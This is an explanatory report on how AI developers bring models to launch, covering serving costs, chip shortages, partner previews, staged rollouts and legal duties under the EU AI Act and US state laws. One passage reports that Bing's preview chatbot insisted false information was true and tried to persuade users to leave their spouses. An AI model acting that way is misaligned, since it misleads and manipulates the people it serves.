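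Each extra user adds a cache that the chips must read at every step, so batching slows everyone down a little. In a simplified model that ignores arithmetic and communication between chips:

speed per user = B / (W + nC)

total speed = nB / (W + nC)

Here B is the amount of memory the server can read per second, W is the size of the weights, C is the average size of a user's cache, and n is the number of users. Suppose B is 10,000 gigabytes per second, W is 100 gigabytes and C is 1 gigabyte.

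| Users | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 50 | 67 | 3,333 |
| 200 | 33 | 6,667 |

Going from 50 users to 200 doubles the total output of the same hardware but halves the speed for each user. A server with 640 gigabytes of memory would run out at 540 users. In practice, memory often runs out before the batch is large enough to keep the chips busy, according to *AlignedServe* (2026).

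Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token and need even more users to become cheap to serve. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for one token, but different users' tokens use different parts, so a large batch may load nearly the whole model, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out. Serving a model to only a few dozen trusted partners may therefore cost much more per answer than serving it to millions of users.

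### The cost of a million tokens

The basic calculation is short:

cost per million tokens = server cost per hour / millions of tokens produced per hour

For example, a server with eight chips at $2.50 an hour each costs $20 an hour. If it produces 2,000 tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour, a million tokens cost about $2.78. Doubling the throughput halves that to about $1.39.

Suppose customers want 10 million tokens a second. The developer needs 5,000 of these servers, which contain 40,000 chips and cost $100,000 an hour. Doubling each server's throughput would free 20,000 chips. A company that can't buy more chips this month may care more about the freed chips than the money saved.

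DeepSeek published figures covering 24 hours of its service in late February 2025. Its V3 and R1 models received 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. More than half of the input needed no fresh processing because DeepSeek had saved the results from earlier prompts on disk. The service used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that the servers cost about $87,100 for the day, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

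Dividing the whole bill by the output gives about $0.52 per million tokens written, including the cost of reading the prompts. A node that was only writing produced about 14,800 tokens a second, which works out at $0.30 per million. A few months later, LMSYS, a group that develops open serving software, set out to match DeepSeek's system on 96 H100 chips. Its *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens. That figure matches the cost of the writing nodes alone at $2 per chip-hour, so it should be compared with DeepSeek's $0.30.

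| Server | Cost per hour | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | $20 | 2,000 | $2.78 |
| DeepSeek, average of all nodes | $16 | 8,600 | $0.52 |
| DeepSeek, writing nodes only | $16 | 14,800 | $0.30 |
| LMSYS, writing nodes only | About $16 | 22,300 | $0.20 |

At DeepSeek's average output per server, the hypothetical demand of 10 million tokens a second would need about 1,170 servers instead of 5,000. Part of the low cost came from serving each user more slowly. DeepSeek's users got only 20 to 22 tokens a second each, so a writing node must have been working on about 700 answers at once.

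DeepSeek also calculated that if it had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have earned $562,027 that day, for a profit equal to 545% of its costs (Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* repeats the calculation). It actually charged less, because V3 was cheaper and the web version was free. The costs also include only chip rental, not training or staff.

In more recent measurements, cost rises steeply with speed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, tests DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's B200 chips. In its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · 每美元性能*, a million tokens cost $0.20 when each user gets 50 tokens a second, $2.34 at 94, and $5.69 at 138. At the firm's figure of $1.95 per chip-hour, each chip serves about 54 users at the slowest speed and less than one at the fastest. A cost per token therefore means little unless the speed is also given.

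Newer hardware can lower the cost of serving a model as much as any change to the model itself. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* lists the cost of serving the older R1 at 54 tokens a second per user as $0.59 per million tokens on H100 chips and $0.082 on the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. These figures count input as well as output tokens, so they aren't comparable with the table. A developer with a new rack arriving in two months has a good financial reason to wait, even if its model is finished.

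### Cutting the cost without starting again

Developers have to make some savings before training begins. DeepSeek redesigned how V4-Pro draws on earlier parts of a long text. With a million tokens of context, the model needs about 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed and about 10% of the cache, according to DeepSeek's announcement as quoted in *DeepSeek V4*, an unofficial compilation. A developer can't easily add a design like this if it finds in the last month before launch that its model is too expensive to serve, but it has other options.

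Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. With eight bits instead of 16, the weights take up half the memory and can be read in half the time. In the example above, halving W would raise the speed with 50 users from 67 tokens a second to 100. Engineers can round the weights after training, which is quick, or train the model with rounded weights during post-training, which usually preserves more of its quality but has to start earlier.

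Rounding also changes the model slightly. Most answers stay about the same, but the model might now answer a request that it only just refused before. This could easily go unnoticed in average benchmark scores, because a few changed refusals hardly affect an average. The developer should repeat at least its automated safety tests on the quantized version. Outside evaluators who tested the unrounded model, like those who got only an early checkpoint, tested a different version from the one being launched.

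Distillation can save much more if it trains a smaller model to imitate a large one, called the teacher, because the smaller model needs less memory and arithmetic for every token. This takes another training run, which can't finish until the teacher is good enough to imitate. It also produces a new model, so the developer has to repeat the full set of tests. The teacher's results can give a rough upper limit on the smaller model's abilities, but they don't show whether it refuses the same requests.

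Speculative decoding uses a small model to guess the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in one step and keeps them up to the first one it rejects, where it supplies a token of its own. If it accepts each guess with probability a, independently of the others, and the small model makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per step is

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With four guesses, each with an 80% chance of acceptance, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per step instead of one. The actual speedup is smaller because guessing takes time, and smaller still in large batches, where the chips have little spare computing capacity for checking the guesses.

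The standard acceptance rule gives every possible answer the same probability as the large model alone would, so testers only need to confirm that the software follows the rule. Some systems accept guesses more loosely to gain speed, which changes the answers and calls for new tests. Engineers can adjust the guessing model after launch because, under the standard rule, a bad guesser only slows the system down.

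The largest models don't fit on one chip, so engineers have to split them. They can divide each layer's arithmetic among several chips, put different layers on different chips, or spread the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across many servers, as DeepSeek did. Splitting leaves more memory on each chip for users' caches and can speed up answers, but the chips then spend time exchanging results. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) includes these exchanges when it calculates the fastest speed available at each cost. Splitting doesn't change the weights, but it can change the order in which chips add numbers. This produces tiny rounding differences, so a short check is usually enough.

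Serving software can take weeks to get right. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V4 ran badly on AMD's chips for the first couple of days after its release in April 2026, and engineers had improved its performance more than 100-fold by day 26. Those engineers were working on a model that was already public, but a developer's own engineers can start much earlier, because speed depends mostly on the model's design and hardly at all on the values of its weights. They can tune the software on an early checkpoint, or even on random weights, while post-training continues. Developers can therefore avoid launching late because of poor software, but they may not be able to avoid delays caused by a shortage of chips.

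### Launches limited by chips

OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 to developers and to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), Plus and Team subscribers would start getting access the following week, and Enterprise and Edu customers the week after. Quartz quoted Sam Altman as writing that OpenAI had wanted to include Plus from the start, "but we've been growing a lot and are out of GPUs", the chips that run the model. He expected to add tens of thousands of GPUs within a week and then give Plus subscribers access (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025)).

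This is unusually clear evidence because Altman named the shortage, the group that had to wait and the delivery that would end the wait. But it covers only the order in which people got the model. OpenAI may also have delayed the launch itself for lack of chips, and these statements don't show whether it did.

Developers didn't have to wait, but they paid 30 times as much for input as they did with GPT-4o and 15 times as much for output, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The high prices probably limited demand among developers, much as the waiting period did in ChatGPT. OpenAI wasn't sure it would keep offering the model to developers, because it had to balance "supporting current capabilities with building future models". So OpenAI was short of GPUs partly because it was unwilling to take more of them away from research.

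DeepSeek had a similar problem with V4, which it released as a preview in two sizes. Pro cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller Flash, a difference DeepSeek attributed to "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. DeepSeek expected slow service until Huawei shipped large numbers of its new Ascend systems in the second half of the year, according to the South China Morning Post. In the meantime, it sent requests for its older models to Flash by default, though anyone could still choose Pro.

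In May, before the Huawei systems were due, DeepSeek made a 75% cut in Pro's price permanent. Either the shortage had eased early or it had never fully explained the price. DeepSeek (2026) announced Pro's general release on 13 August, 16 weeks after the preview. It also set off-peak prices at half the peak price, which encourages customers to use chips that would otherwise sit idle. The same announcement described major improvements to the model's agentic abilities, so chips may not have been the only reason for the 16-week gap.

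Moonshot suspended new subscriptions to Kimi K3 on 19 July 2026, days after the model's launch, saying that demand had come close to the limits of its capacity over the previous 48 hours. Existing subscribers kept their access, though many users found the model noticeably slower than its American rivals. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which would let other companies serve the model on their own chips.

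American companies had more chips but also more customers. By April, OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised prices and limited usage, according to Fortune (2026). On 10 September, a week after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused new sign-ups to its $200 plan because it was short of computing capacity, even though that capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that the company had stopped selling a cheaper plan for the same reason in November 2023.

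### Why outsiders can't easily tell

Astra's launch shows how hard it is to separate a shortage of chips from other causes of delay. OpenAI released the model to a limited set of business customers on 3 September and to paying subscribers over the following days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the limited release would also give the company time to add capacity for "a very large model" (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). The same article reports that OpenAI had already delayed Astra to add safeguards and had submitted it to the US government for review. Osmonbekov attributes the limited first release to capacity alone, while Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* attributes the delay to safety alone.

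Staff at OpenAI had been using Astra for weeks before the launch. This shows that the model worked, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI could serve it to the public, because a few thousand employees need far fewer chips. The GPT-5.6 launch had looked much the same from outside, but in that case the government had asked OpenAI to restrict access. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer".

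The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks, which frees up hardly any chips, so that restriction is about safety. The pause in sign-ups was about capacity, since it applied to the customers who used the most computing power and didn't affect existing accounts. OpenAI may have made subscribers wait a few days in early September for either reason, or both.

Other effects of a chip shortage leave even less evidence. If a company waits a month for new servers before it announces a model, the public never learns of the delay. A company that offers a model only to its highest-paying subscribers may be short of chips or may want to sell more subscriptions. If it distils a large model into a small one and launches only the small one, customers may never hear that the large one existed. Even when they hear of an unreleased model, as with Mythos Preview, they can disagree about whether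 the cost of serving it was part of the reason for keeping it private.

Companies could settle some of these questions by publishing the date when a model passed its last required test and the date when enough chips were ready to serve it. They have commercial reasons not to, because competitors would learn from the second date how much computing power a company has to spare.

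## Building the product and picking the launch date

A model that runs on enough chips still needs a product around it. That product includes an app or an API, connections to other software, a price, usage limits, instructions, and customer support. Developers can start most of this work months before post-training ends, and they often let outside companies start building on the model early too.

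### Product work before the model is ready

Designers can build an app's screens around an older model and swap in the new one later. Programmers who use the model through an API need stable request formats, because a change can break their software.

Tools need stable formats too. To search the web, for example, a model writes a request in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model learns this format in post-training, so the developer has to choose it early.

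Cloud companies that resell a model can sign contracts and prepare servers in advance. They then have to install the final weights and check that the model answers as well on their machines as on the developer's.

Developers rarely publish their product schedules, so the division below is an estimate.

| Task | Possible with an early checkpoint | Needs the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Designing and building it | Checking the speed and length of answers |
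| API and documentation | Choosing formats, drafting guides | Correcting examples and stated limits |
| Tool connections | Building them, training the model on the formats | Repeating the tests of tool use |
| Customer trials | Finding uses, writing prompts | Retesting the prompts |
| Routing between models | Writing the software, collecting examples | Deciding which questions go to which model |
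| Prices and usage limits | Rough estimates | Final figures, based on measured cost |
| Cloud partners | Contracts and servers | Installing the weights, comparing answers |
| Support | Drafting help pages | Adding known faults |

### GPT-4's early partners

The language-learning company Duolingo got access to GPT-4 in September 2022, about six months before the launch. Klinton Bicknell, its head of AI, described the work in an interview with Melendez (2023), in *Duolingo*. His team wanted a feature that would explain to learners why an answer was wrong. The team built a prototype in about a day, and it worked about 70% of the time. In some of the failures, the model invented a reason that had nothing to do with the learner's mistake.

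Duolingo spent the next months making the feature reliable. Staff had the model explain many answers, and people who knew the language judged the results. The explanations had to be accurate, free of grammatical jargon, and kind enough not to discourage anyone. Duolingo also met with OpenAI every week and gave it post-training data to improve GPT-4 for this kind of use.

Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free lessons online, also saw the model in September. In December it began building prototypes and red-teaming with OpenAI, according to DiCerbo's timeline in *AI and Education*. Its staff wrote more than 100 examples of how a tutor should talk to a student. The payments company Stripe had much less time because it joined the trial only in January 2023, according to The Paypers. It took 100 employees off their usual jobs to look for uses. They listed 50, and after testing, 15 looked strong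 enough to build into Stripe's platform (OpenAI's *Stripe*, 2023).

OpenAI had commercial reasons to run these trials. It hired a head of sales in June 2022, and her team offered companies the GPT-4 API and engineers to help them use it, according to *OpenAI Gears Up for Business*, a summary of reporting by The Information. By launch day, OpenAI had customers with working products.

Some of those products were in use before launch day. Duolingo gave its GPT-4 features to a limited group of users around early February 2023, more than a month before OpenAI announced the model.

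### Bing before GPT-4 had a name

Microsoft did the same thing on a much larger scale. On 7 February 2023 it opened a limited preview of a new Bing search engine with a chatbot. Anyone could try sample searches, and Microsoft planned to admit millions of people from a waitlist within weeks. It described the model behind Bing only as a "next-generation" OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. On 14 March, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of it for five weeks (GeekWire).

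OpenAI shared GPT-4 with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. In *Building the New Bing*, Jordi Ribas, who ran Microsoft's search business, explains what his staff built around it. GPT-4's training data stopped at a fixed date, so Microsoft added software that turned a user's question into a series of searches. The model then wrote its answer from the results, a method called grounding, and Bing added citations and extras such as weather reports.

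Microsoft staff argued over the interface. Some wanted to add the model's answer to an ordinary page of search results, and others wanted to replace that page with a conversation. Ribas plotted the searches each side used as examples and found that the first group mostly chose searches for a particular website, while the second chose research tasks such as planning a trip. Microsoft built both modes and let users switch between them. Its designers could do this work without the final model because the design depended on what people search for.

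Fortune (2023) reported that during the public preview, the chatbot sometimes insisted that false information was true or tried to persuade users to leave their spouses. Microsoft found that very long conversations confused the model, so it capped their length. Microsoft also planned to give the model four times as much search data. Ribas wrote that his team had learned more from two weeks with real users than from several months in the lab.

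Microsoft had an earlier warning. It had tested a chatbot codenamed Sydney with users in India, and in November 2022 some of them reported that it was rude in almost exactly the way Bing's users later described (ZDNET's *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*). The version in India may not have used GPT-4, and it's unclear whether the complaints reached anyone who could have postponed the preview.

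Bing also complicates OpenAI's claim that it waited more than six months to deploy GPT-4. Counted to the Bing preview on 7 February 2023, the wait exceeded six months only if training ended in the first week of August 2022. Members of the public were using an early version while OpenAI was still testing and improving the model, so an official launch date can overstate how long a developer kept a model from the public. OpenAI could fairly reply that a limited preview by another company wasn't its own launch, and that the model kept changing until March.

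### GPT-5's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT users got several models under one name. A program called a router sent most questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower "thinking" model. According to Fortune (2025), Sam Altman presented this setup as a way to replace ChatGPT's confusing list of models.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router considered the type of conversation, the question's difficulty, whether the answer needed tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on live data, including when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred, and which answers were correct. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the models took over.

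The router's cut-off between easy and hard questions has a large effect on cost. Suppose a thinking answer costs ten times as much as a fast one, and the router sends a share q of questions to the thinking model. The average cost, measured in fast answers, is

(1 − q) + 10q = 1 + 9q

If q rises from 10% to 20%, the average goes from 1.9 to 2.8, so the same traffic needs about 47% more computing. The right cut-off also depends on how well each model answers, which OpenAI can't know until both are nearly final. So even if engineers write the router early, they have to tune it when there is little time left to find faults.

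The router broke on launch day. In a post on 8 August, reproduced in Willison (2025), Altman wrote that it was out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. He didn't give technical details, but hard questions presumably went to the fast model. Testing each model on its own would not have caught this, because the fault was in the software that chose between them.

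OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice as each account received GPT-5 (Willison). Many users wanted GPT-4o back, and within a day Altman agreed to restore it for paying users. He also promised to double GPT-5's usage limits for Plus subscribers, adjust the router's cut-off, show which model was answering, and make it easier to choose the thinking model manually.

A few days later, users could choose "Auto", "Fast" or "Thinking" themselves, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. OpenAI also raised the weekly limit on messages with manually selected thinking from 200 to 3,000.

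OpenAI later also used the router to send conversations with people in acute distress to a reasoning model, so a broken router could have affected safety as well as quality. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated the fast model and reported that it now handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model, which made the routing less important (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*).

In December, OpenAI stopped automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost-cutting in its title. By March 2026, paying users had to open a settings menu to find automatic switching (Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026)).

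Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* predicted that OpenAI would make slower, more considered changes now that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. OpenAI did become more willing to release a model in stages, though it didn't noticeably slow down.

### GPT-6 in stages

OpenAI released parts of the GPT-6 family to different customers over several weeks in 2026. The dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Work is the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks, such as preparing documents, and Chat is for ordinary conversation.

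| Date | Models | Where | Who got them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Work and Codex | Depended on the plan |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Work and Codex | Pro first, then Plus and organisations |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol | Chat | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise |
| 8 October | GPT-6 Luna | Chat | Free and Go |

Chat users got GPT-6 Sol 15 days after the first Work and Codex users. It came with a new interface that could add diagrams, calculators and games to an answer and start showing the answer before the model had finished thinking. By then, OpenAI had begun giving the next version, GPT-6.1 Sol, to Pro subscribers in Work and Codex.

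OpenAI didn't explain the gap. It may have needed another two weeks to finish the new interface, wanted to see how the models performed with fewer users, or needed more chips for Chat. If the interface was the cause, building the product around GPT-6 Sol took longer than preparing its successor for release.

Staged access also makes it harder to name a launch date. A subscriber who used Codex could reasonably say GPT-6 Sol launched on 22 September, and one who only used Chat could say 7 October. Some companies may have got GPT-6.1 Sol later still, because their administrators had to switch it on.

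### How companies choose the day

A company can finish the work and then pick a launch date, or pick the date first and fit the work to it. The choice matters most when the work runs late, because a company that picked the date first has to launch with fewer features, admit fewer customers, or cut testing time instead of moving the date. OpenAI reportedly cut testing time for GPT-4o in 2024 to meet its launch date.

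GPT-5 looks more like the first case, at least until its final weeks. It arrived much later than OpenAI had originally expected and promised, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). OpenAI was evidently willing to miss its own date, though we can't tell from the delay alone which part of the work was late. The launch was more rushed. Altman admitted that OpenAI had expected "some bumpiness as we roll out so many things at once", so the company had accepted some risk of faults to launch everything together.

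Companies can accept this risk more easily when they can fix or withdraw a product after launch. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in flagged content.

Partners are one reason to fix a launch date in advance. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Khan Academy released its GPT-4 tutor, Khanmigo, in a limited pilot (Khan Academy's *Top AI-in-Education Moments of 2023*), OpenAI published a page about Stripe's use of the model, and Microsoft confirmed that Bing was running it. OpenAI must have told at least some of its partners the date beforehand, and a late change would have disrupted their plans. It's less clear whether OpenAI waited for its partners or they hurried to meet its date.

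A developer conference makes a launch date harder to move, because speakers and guests have to book months ahead. The ChatGPT release notes have 16 entries for 29 September 2026, including new models, a $500 subscription and always-on agents. If each item had an independent 95% chance of being ready by that day, the chance of all 16 being ready would be 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. OpenAI probably held back some that were finished earlier so it could announce them together, and it may have rushed others. This is a guess based on the number of entries, since the notes don't mention an event.

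A rival's launch is much weaker evidence of why a company chose its launch date. Several large companies now release models all year, so some launches will fall close together by chance. Google announced Argon on 30 September, one day after OpenAI's 16 entries. Either company might have been reacting to the other, or the dates might be a coincidence. A rival's launch can also lead a company either to hurry to get its own news out first or to wait a week for more attention.

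The effect of financing on launch dates is harder still to document. A company raising money has reason to show investors a new model before they invest, and not to admit that this affected the date. Microsoft's finance chief held a call with investors on the afternoon of the Bing launch, which shows that Microsoft thought the launch would interest them, but not that it chose the day for their benefit.

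A plan to retire an older model can also put pressure on its replacement's launch date. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 and moved its users' conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant and versions of GPT-5.4. It had launched GPT-5.4 Thinking six days earlier. If the newer models had been late, OpenAI could probably have moved users to GPT-5.2, which was already available, so the short gap may not mean the deadline was tight.

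Retiring a model can free chips for newer ones, and OpenAI said it was retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 to improve service for newer models. But users need time to adjust. After the GPT-5 launch, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before OpenAI removed GPT-4o again. In January 2026, OpenAI gave subscribers 15 days' notice. It later gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

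## Legal review and required documents

While other staff build the product, the company's lawyers look for legal reasons not to launch it. They also make sure staff finish the legally required documents by launch day. Much of this work can start early because it concerns data the company collected before training, but some of it depends on the final model.

### What the lawyers check

Lawyers need to review copyright first, before pretraining, because a company can't simply delete a book from a model it has already trained. The surest remedy is to train again without the book. The lawyers need to know where each dataset came from, what its licence allows, and whether the owner has opted out of AI training. By launch, they can do little more than estimate the risk of a lawsuit and check that the model doesn't reproduce long passages. In 2025, for example, Reddit sued Anthropic for allegedly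 scraping users' comments to train its Claude models, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a survey by an Irish research group.

Privacy law applies both to personal data in the training set and to customers' conversations with the model. Safety work can make it harder to comply with the rules on conversations. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that this change "carries real costs for us with customers". A customer whose contract promised faster deletion would presumably have needed new terms, so lawyers have to find such contracts before launch. They also check agreements with data suppliers and with the cloud companies that will resell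 the model.

Consumer law forbids misleading advertising, so lawyers compare each advertised claim with the evidence, which has to come from the version that customers will get. This check should catch mistakes like the one Meta made when it launched Llama 4 and advertised an arena score from a version that people couldn't download. Lawyers can't finish the check until the final test results arrive.

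Export controls restrict what a company can send abroad. Under US rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". A developer may therefore need to know the nationalities of its users and engineers.

Listed companies must also avoid misleading their investors. If executives have told shareholders to expect a model this quarter and it then fails a safety test, lawyers have to decide whether the company must correct the statement. Companies planning to list have similar worries. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a public listing in June 2026, shortly before the government restricted its newest models.

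### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Its duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Building the model into the developer's own product can count as placing it on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four things that every such developer must prepare:

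- technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request
- information for companies that want to build the model into their own systems
- a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to respect owners' opt-outs
- a public summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office

Developers of open-source models can skip the first two, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk, which includes frontier models. Developers of these models must also test them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents.

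These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

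Much of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't listed. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying.

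### The Model Report

Signatories to the Code that have a systemic-risk model must write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. According to the Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's governance framework has the same requirement. The Model Report must also describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

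The developer must supply all relevant test results, explain how it obtained them, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples make it harder for the developer to show only flattering examples. If no independent evaluator took part, the developer must explain why the Code allowed that.

The report's deadline is more flexible than its required contents. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the reasons for launching, but the full test results can come later.

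The company must also confirm its safety framework no later than two weeks before the launch. This is probably no obstacle for an established developer, which can reuse its existing framework. A new developer that finishes its first framework in week 11 can't launch until week 13, even if everything else is ready in week 12.

If the company later makes a deliberate change that materially undermines the case for the model's safety, it must repeat the full risk assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. Incident reports have separate deadlines, which apply throughout a model's life, including before launch. For example, the company must normally submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days of learning that the model was involved.

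### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

By the time a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, the law requires it to publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all of this in a system card instead of writing a separate document. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

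New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to large frontier developers and requires them to publish a safety protocol. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

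Legislators in both states considered requiring outside review. New York's first version of RAISE included the requirement, but it met fierce opposition and is not in the signed law. California added a similar rule to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Under both final laws, developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside reviewer.

Illinois's SB 315, which also covers frontier developers, by contrast requires outside audits from 2028. The effect on launches will depend on what the auditors examine. If they review a company's procedures on a fixed schedule, it can launch models between audits, but if they have to examine each new model first, the audit could delay the launch.

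CSIS found that all the European and US laws and bills it compared shared a few core duties, including assessing risks and publishing a safety framework. A company can therefore reuse much of its text across jurisdictions, but the EU covers a wider range of risks than the US states do, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

### Documents, tests and the power to block

A rule that only requires a company to publish a document need not delay a launch if the company writes the document in time. A rule that requires testing takes longer to meet, but a careful developer would do much of the testing anyway. A rule that lets a regulator block a model can delay a launch even when the developer has finished all its work.

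| Rule | Document due by launch | Duty to test | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training summary and technical documentation | For systemic-risk models | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report, at least in interim form | Full risk assessment before launch | The developer must hold back a model if it judges the risks unacceptable |
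| California SB 53 | Transparency report | The developer assesses catastrophic risk under its own framework | None before launch |
| US export controls | None tied to a launch | None | The government can restrict access by foreign nationals |

The EU doesn't require approval before a launch. A developer can wait until launch day to send the AI Office its Model Report, so the office might find a problem only after people have started using the model. The office can then start a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests a measure, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply with the request.

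Under the Code, the developer first decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. A signatory that finds them unacceptable has to restrict or withhold the model, add protections, and assess the risks again. This could cause a long delay, but only if the company makes a finding against its own interest. The company also chooses the standard of acceptable risk, though it has to justify that standard in its framework.

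### When staff can write the documents

The table uses the earlier hypothetical schedule, with post-training ending in week 8, final tests in week 10 and the launch in week 12.

| Document | What staff can draft by week 8 | What needs final test results | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All of it | Nothing | Week 10 |
| Copyright policy | All of it | Nothing | Week 12 |
| EU training summary | Nearly all of it, with late training data added in week 9 | Nothing | Week 12 |
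| EU technical documentation | Design, training and test methods | Final scores | Week 12 |
| Model Report | Risk scenarios and security measures | Scores, samples and the case for launching | Week 12, or week 15 after an interim report |
| California transparency report | Languages, uses and restrictions | Summary of the risk assessment | Week 12 |
| Advertising | Layout and general description | Claims about performance | Week 12 |

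The documents cause no delay here. If serving work had ended in week 9, the launch would have had to wait for them, and the interim report could have shortened the wait. For example, if staff needed two working days for the interim report and the other essential documents, instead of five for the full set, the company could launch three working days earlier and finish the rest afterwards.

The training summary should never delay a launch, since staff know what went into pretraining long before the final tests. If the summary isn't ready, the company probably started writing it too late, kept poor records, or hesitated over how much to reveal.

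### What companies have published

OpenAI launched GPT-5 five days after the EU duties took effect in August 2025. Google launched Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral, a French developer, followed with its third series of models. All three companies had signed the Code, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, found that none of them had published a training summary with the detail the template requires. OpenAI described GPT-5's training data in a single sentence about public, licensed and user-provided data. The piece suggested that developers were delaying because the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules.

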